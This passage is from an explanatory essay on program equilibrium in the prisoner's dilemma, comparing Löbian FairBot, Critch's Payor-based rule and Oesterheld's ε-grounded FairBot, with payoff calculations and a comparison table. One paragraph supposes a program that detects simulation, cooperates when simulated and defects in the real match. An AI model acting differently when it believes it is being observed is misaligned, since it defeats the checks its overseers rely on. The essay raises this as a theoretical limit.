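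The agent could also cooperate only when it is 99% sure that its opponent will. This protects it from DefectBot, but two such agents are no longer guaranteed to cooperate. They cooperate if both are sure the other will cooperate and defect if both are sure the other will defect, and both outcomes are stable.

*Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) explains why researchers still want a probabilistic version. Cooperation based on Löb's theorem can fail because the players use proof systems of slightly different strength, even if each is confident that both systems are sound. The post calls Payor's lemma "much more amenable to probabilistic generalization". But Critch's rule works only for games where someone has already specified what counts as cooperation, and the post's author had not yet found a probabilistic procedure for decisions in general, which would also have to deal with DefectBot.

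### Running the opponent's program

A program can avoid proofs by running its opponent's code, provided the two programs don't end up simulating each other forever. Caspar Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot (2019) prevents this by cooperating with a small probability ε without running the opponent's code. Otherwise it runs that code to see how the opponent plays against ε-grounded FairBot, and copies the result.

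Suppose ε is 5%. When two copies meet, each run has a 5% chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain, and otherwise starts another run. The chain averages 1/0.05, or 20 runs, counting the first. The chance that it exceeds 100 runs is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the chance that it never ends is zero. Each earlier run copies the last run's move, so both programs always cooperate.

The outcome is the same even if the two programs have different values of ε or different code, as long as both follow this rule. It does depend on the move that ends the chain. Two programs that *defect* with probability 5%, and otherwise copy, always defect. The designer therefore has to choose the right default, whereas with FairBot, Löb's theorem rules out mutual defection.

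Against DefectBot, the grounded program cooperates 5% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, it earns 0.95 on average and DefectBot earns 1.10, compared with 1 each when FairBot meets DefectBot. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain. When ε is 1%, DefectBot exploits the program in one match in a hundred, and two copies playing each other need 100 runs on average.

This small loss does not make it profitable to defect. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability q. The grounded program then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95q. In this game a player earns 1, plus 2 if the other player cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. The opponent therefore earns

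1 + 2(0.05 + 0.95q) − q = 1.1 + 0.9q

The opponent's payoff is highest when q is 1, where it earns 2. No program can do better against a grounded FairBot, so two grounded FairBots form a program equilibrium. The same holds for any ε up to 50%.

The calculation assumes that an opponent behaves the same way in a simulation as in the real match. A program that could detect simulation could cooperate when simulated, defect in the real match and earn 3 every time. In the standard game, a program can't detect simulation because it receives the same input in both cases.

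Levine reports that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have characterised the equilibria that simulating programs can reach, and that supporters consider simulation more robust and "less mind-bending" than the Löbian approach.

Larger groups are a problem for the simplest version. With three players, each run that does not stop starts two more, one to simulate each opponent. If s is the chance that a run and everything it starts will finish, then s = 0.05 + 0.95s². The relevant solution is s = 1/19, or about 5%. Raising ε from 5% to 50% would make the runs finish, but the programs would then cooperate with a defector half the time. If all runs at the same depth shared one random draw, they would stop together, although the number of runs would double at each level unless the programs reused results. Critch's group theorem does not require shared random draws.

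### A simulating program against a proving one

Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and provability "two sides of the same coin", because a completed simulation is a proof of what the simulated program does. This raises the question of whether the grounded FairBot cooperates with DupocBot(k), the version of FairBot that considers proofs of up to k characters. Suppose DupocBot(k) requires a proof that its opponent cooperates whatever the opponent's random draws, and let p(k) be the sentence that the grounded FairBot cooperates with DupocBot(k) whatever the grounded FairBot's random draws.

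1. If DupocBot finds a proof of p(k), it cooperates.
2. The grounded program then cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot.
3. So □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem, p(k) is provable within the limit for large k.

Both programs therefore cooperate when k is large enough. But in 95% of matches the grounded program has to run DupocBot's entire proof search, so it does not avoid the computation that proofs require when its opponent uses them.

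PrudentBot is stricter and cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against DefectBot. The grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it, and the grounded program cooperates with PrudentBot only 5% of the time. A version of PrudentBot that accepted a 95% chance of defection against DefectBot might avoid this.

### The three approaches compared

The middle column describes Critch's rule for groups, and the last one the grounded FairBot with ε at 5%.

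| | FairBot | Critch's rule | Grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What cooperation requires** | Löb's theorem | D1 and a weak form of D2 | Random draws and the ability to run the opponent |
| **Exploitation** | None if PA is sound | None if all players use PA and it is sound; possible with other boxes | In 5% of matches against DefectBot |
| **Cost** | A proof search | A proof search | 20 runs on average against a copy |
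| **Cooperates with** | Itself, CooperateBot, PrudentBot | Others with the same rule, CooperateBot; same as FairBot if there are two players and both use PA | Itself, CooperateBot, DupocBot with a large budget |

Supporters of proof and supporters of simulation disagree about which needs less computation. *Acausal normalcy* (2023) argues that formal proofs are much more efficient, because nested arguments can avoid the endless recursion of nested simulations. This is plausible if the players already know which proof to look for. Otherwise they face an exponentially long search, while two grounded FairBots usually finish after a few dozen short runs. The shorter argument from Payor's lemma might shorten the search, but nobody has worked out by how much. The discussion under Critch's post contains only a rough sketch of a version for proofs of bounded length, without the calculations.
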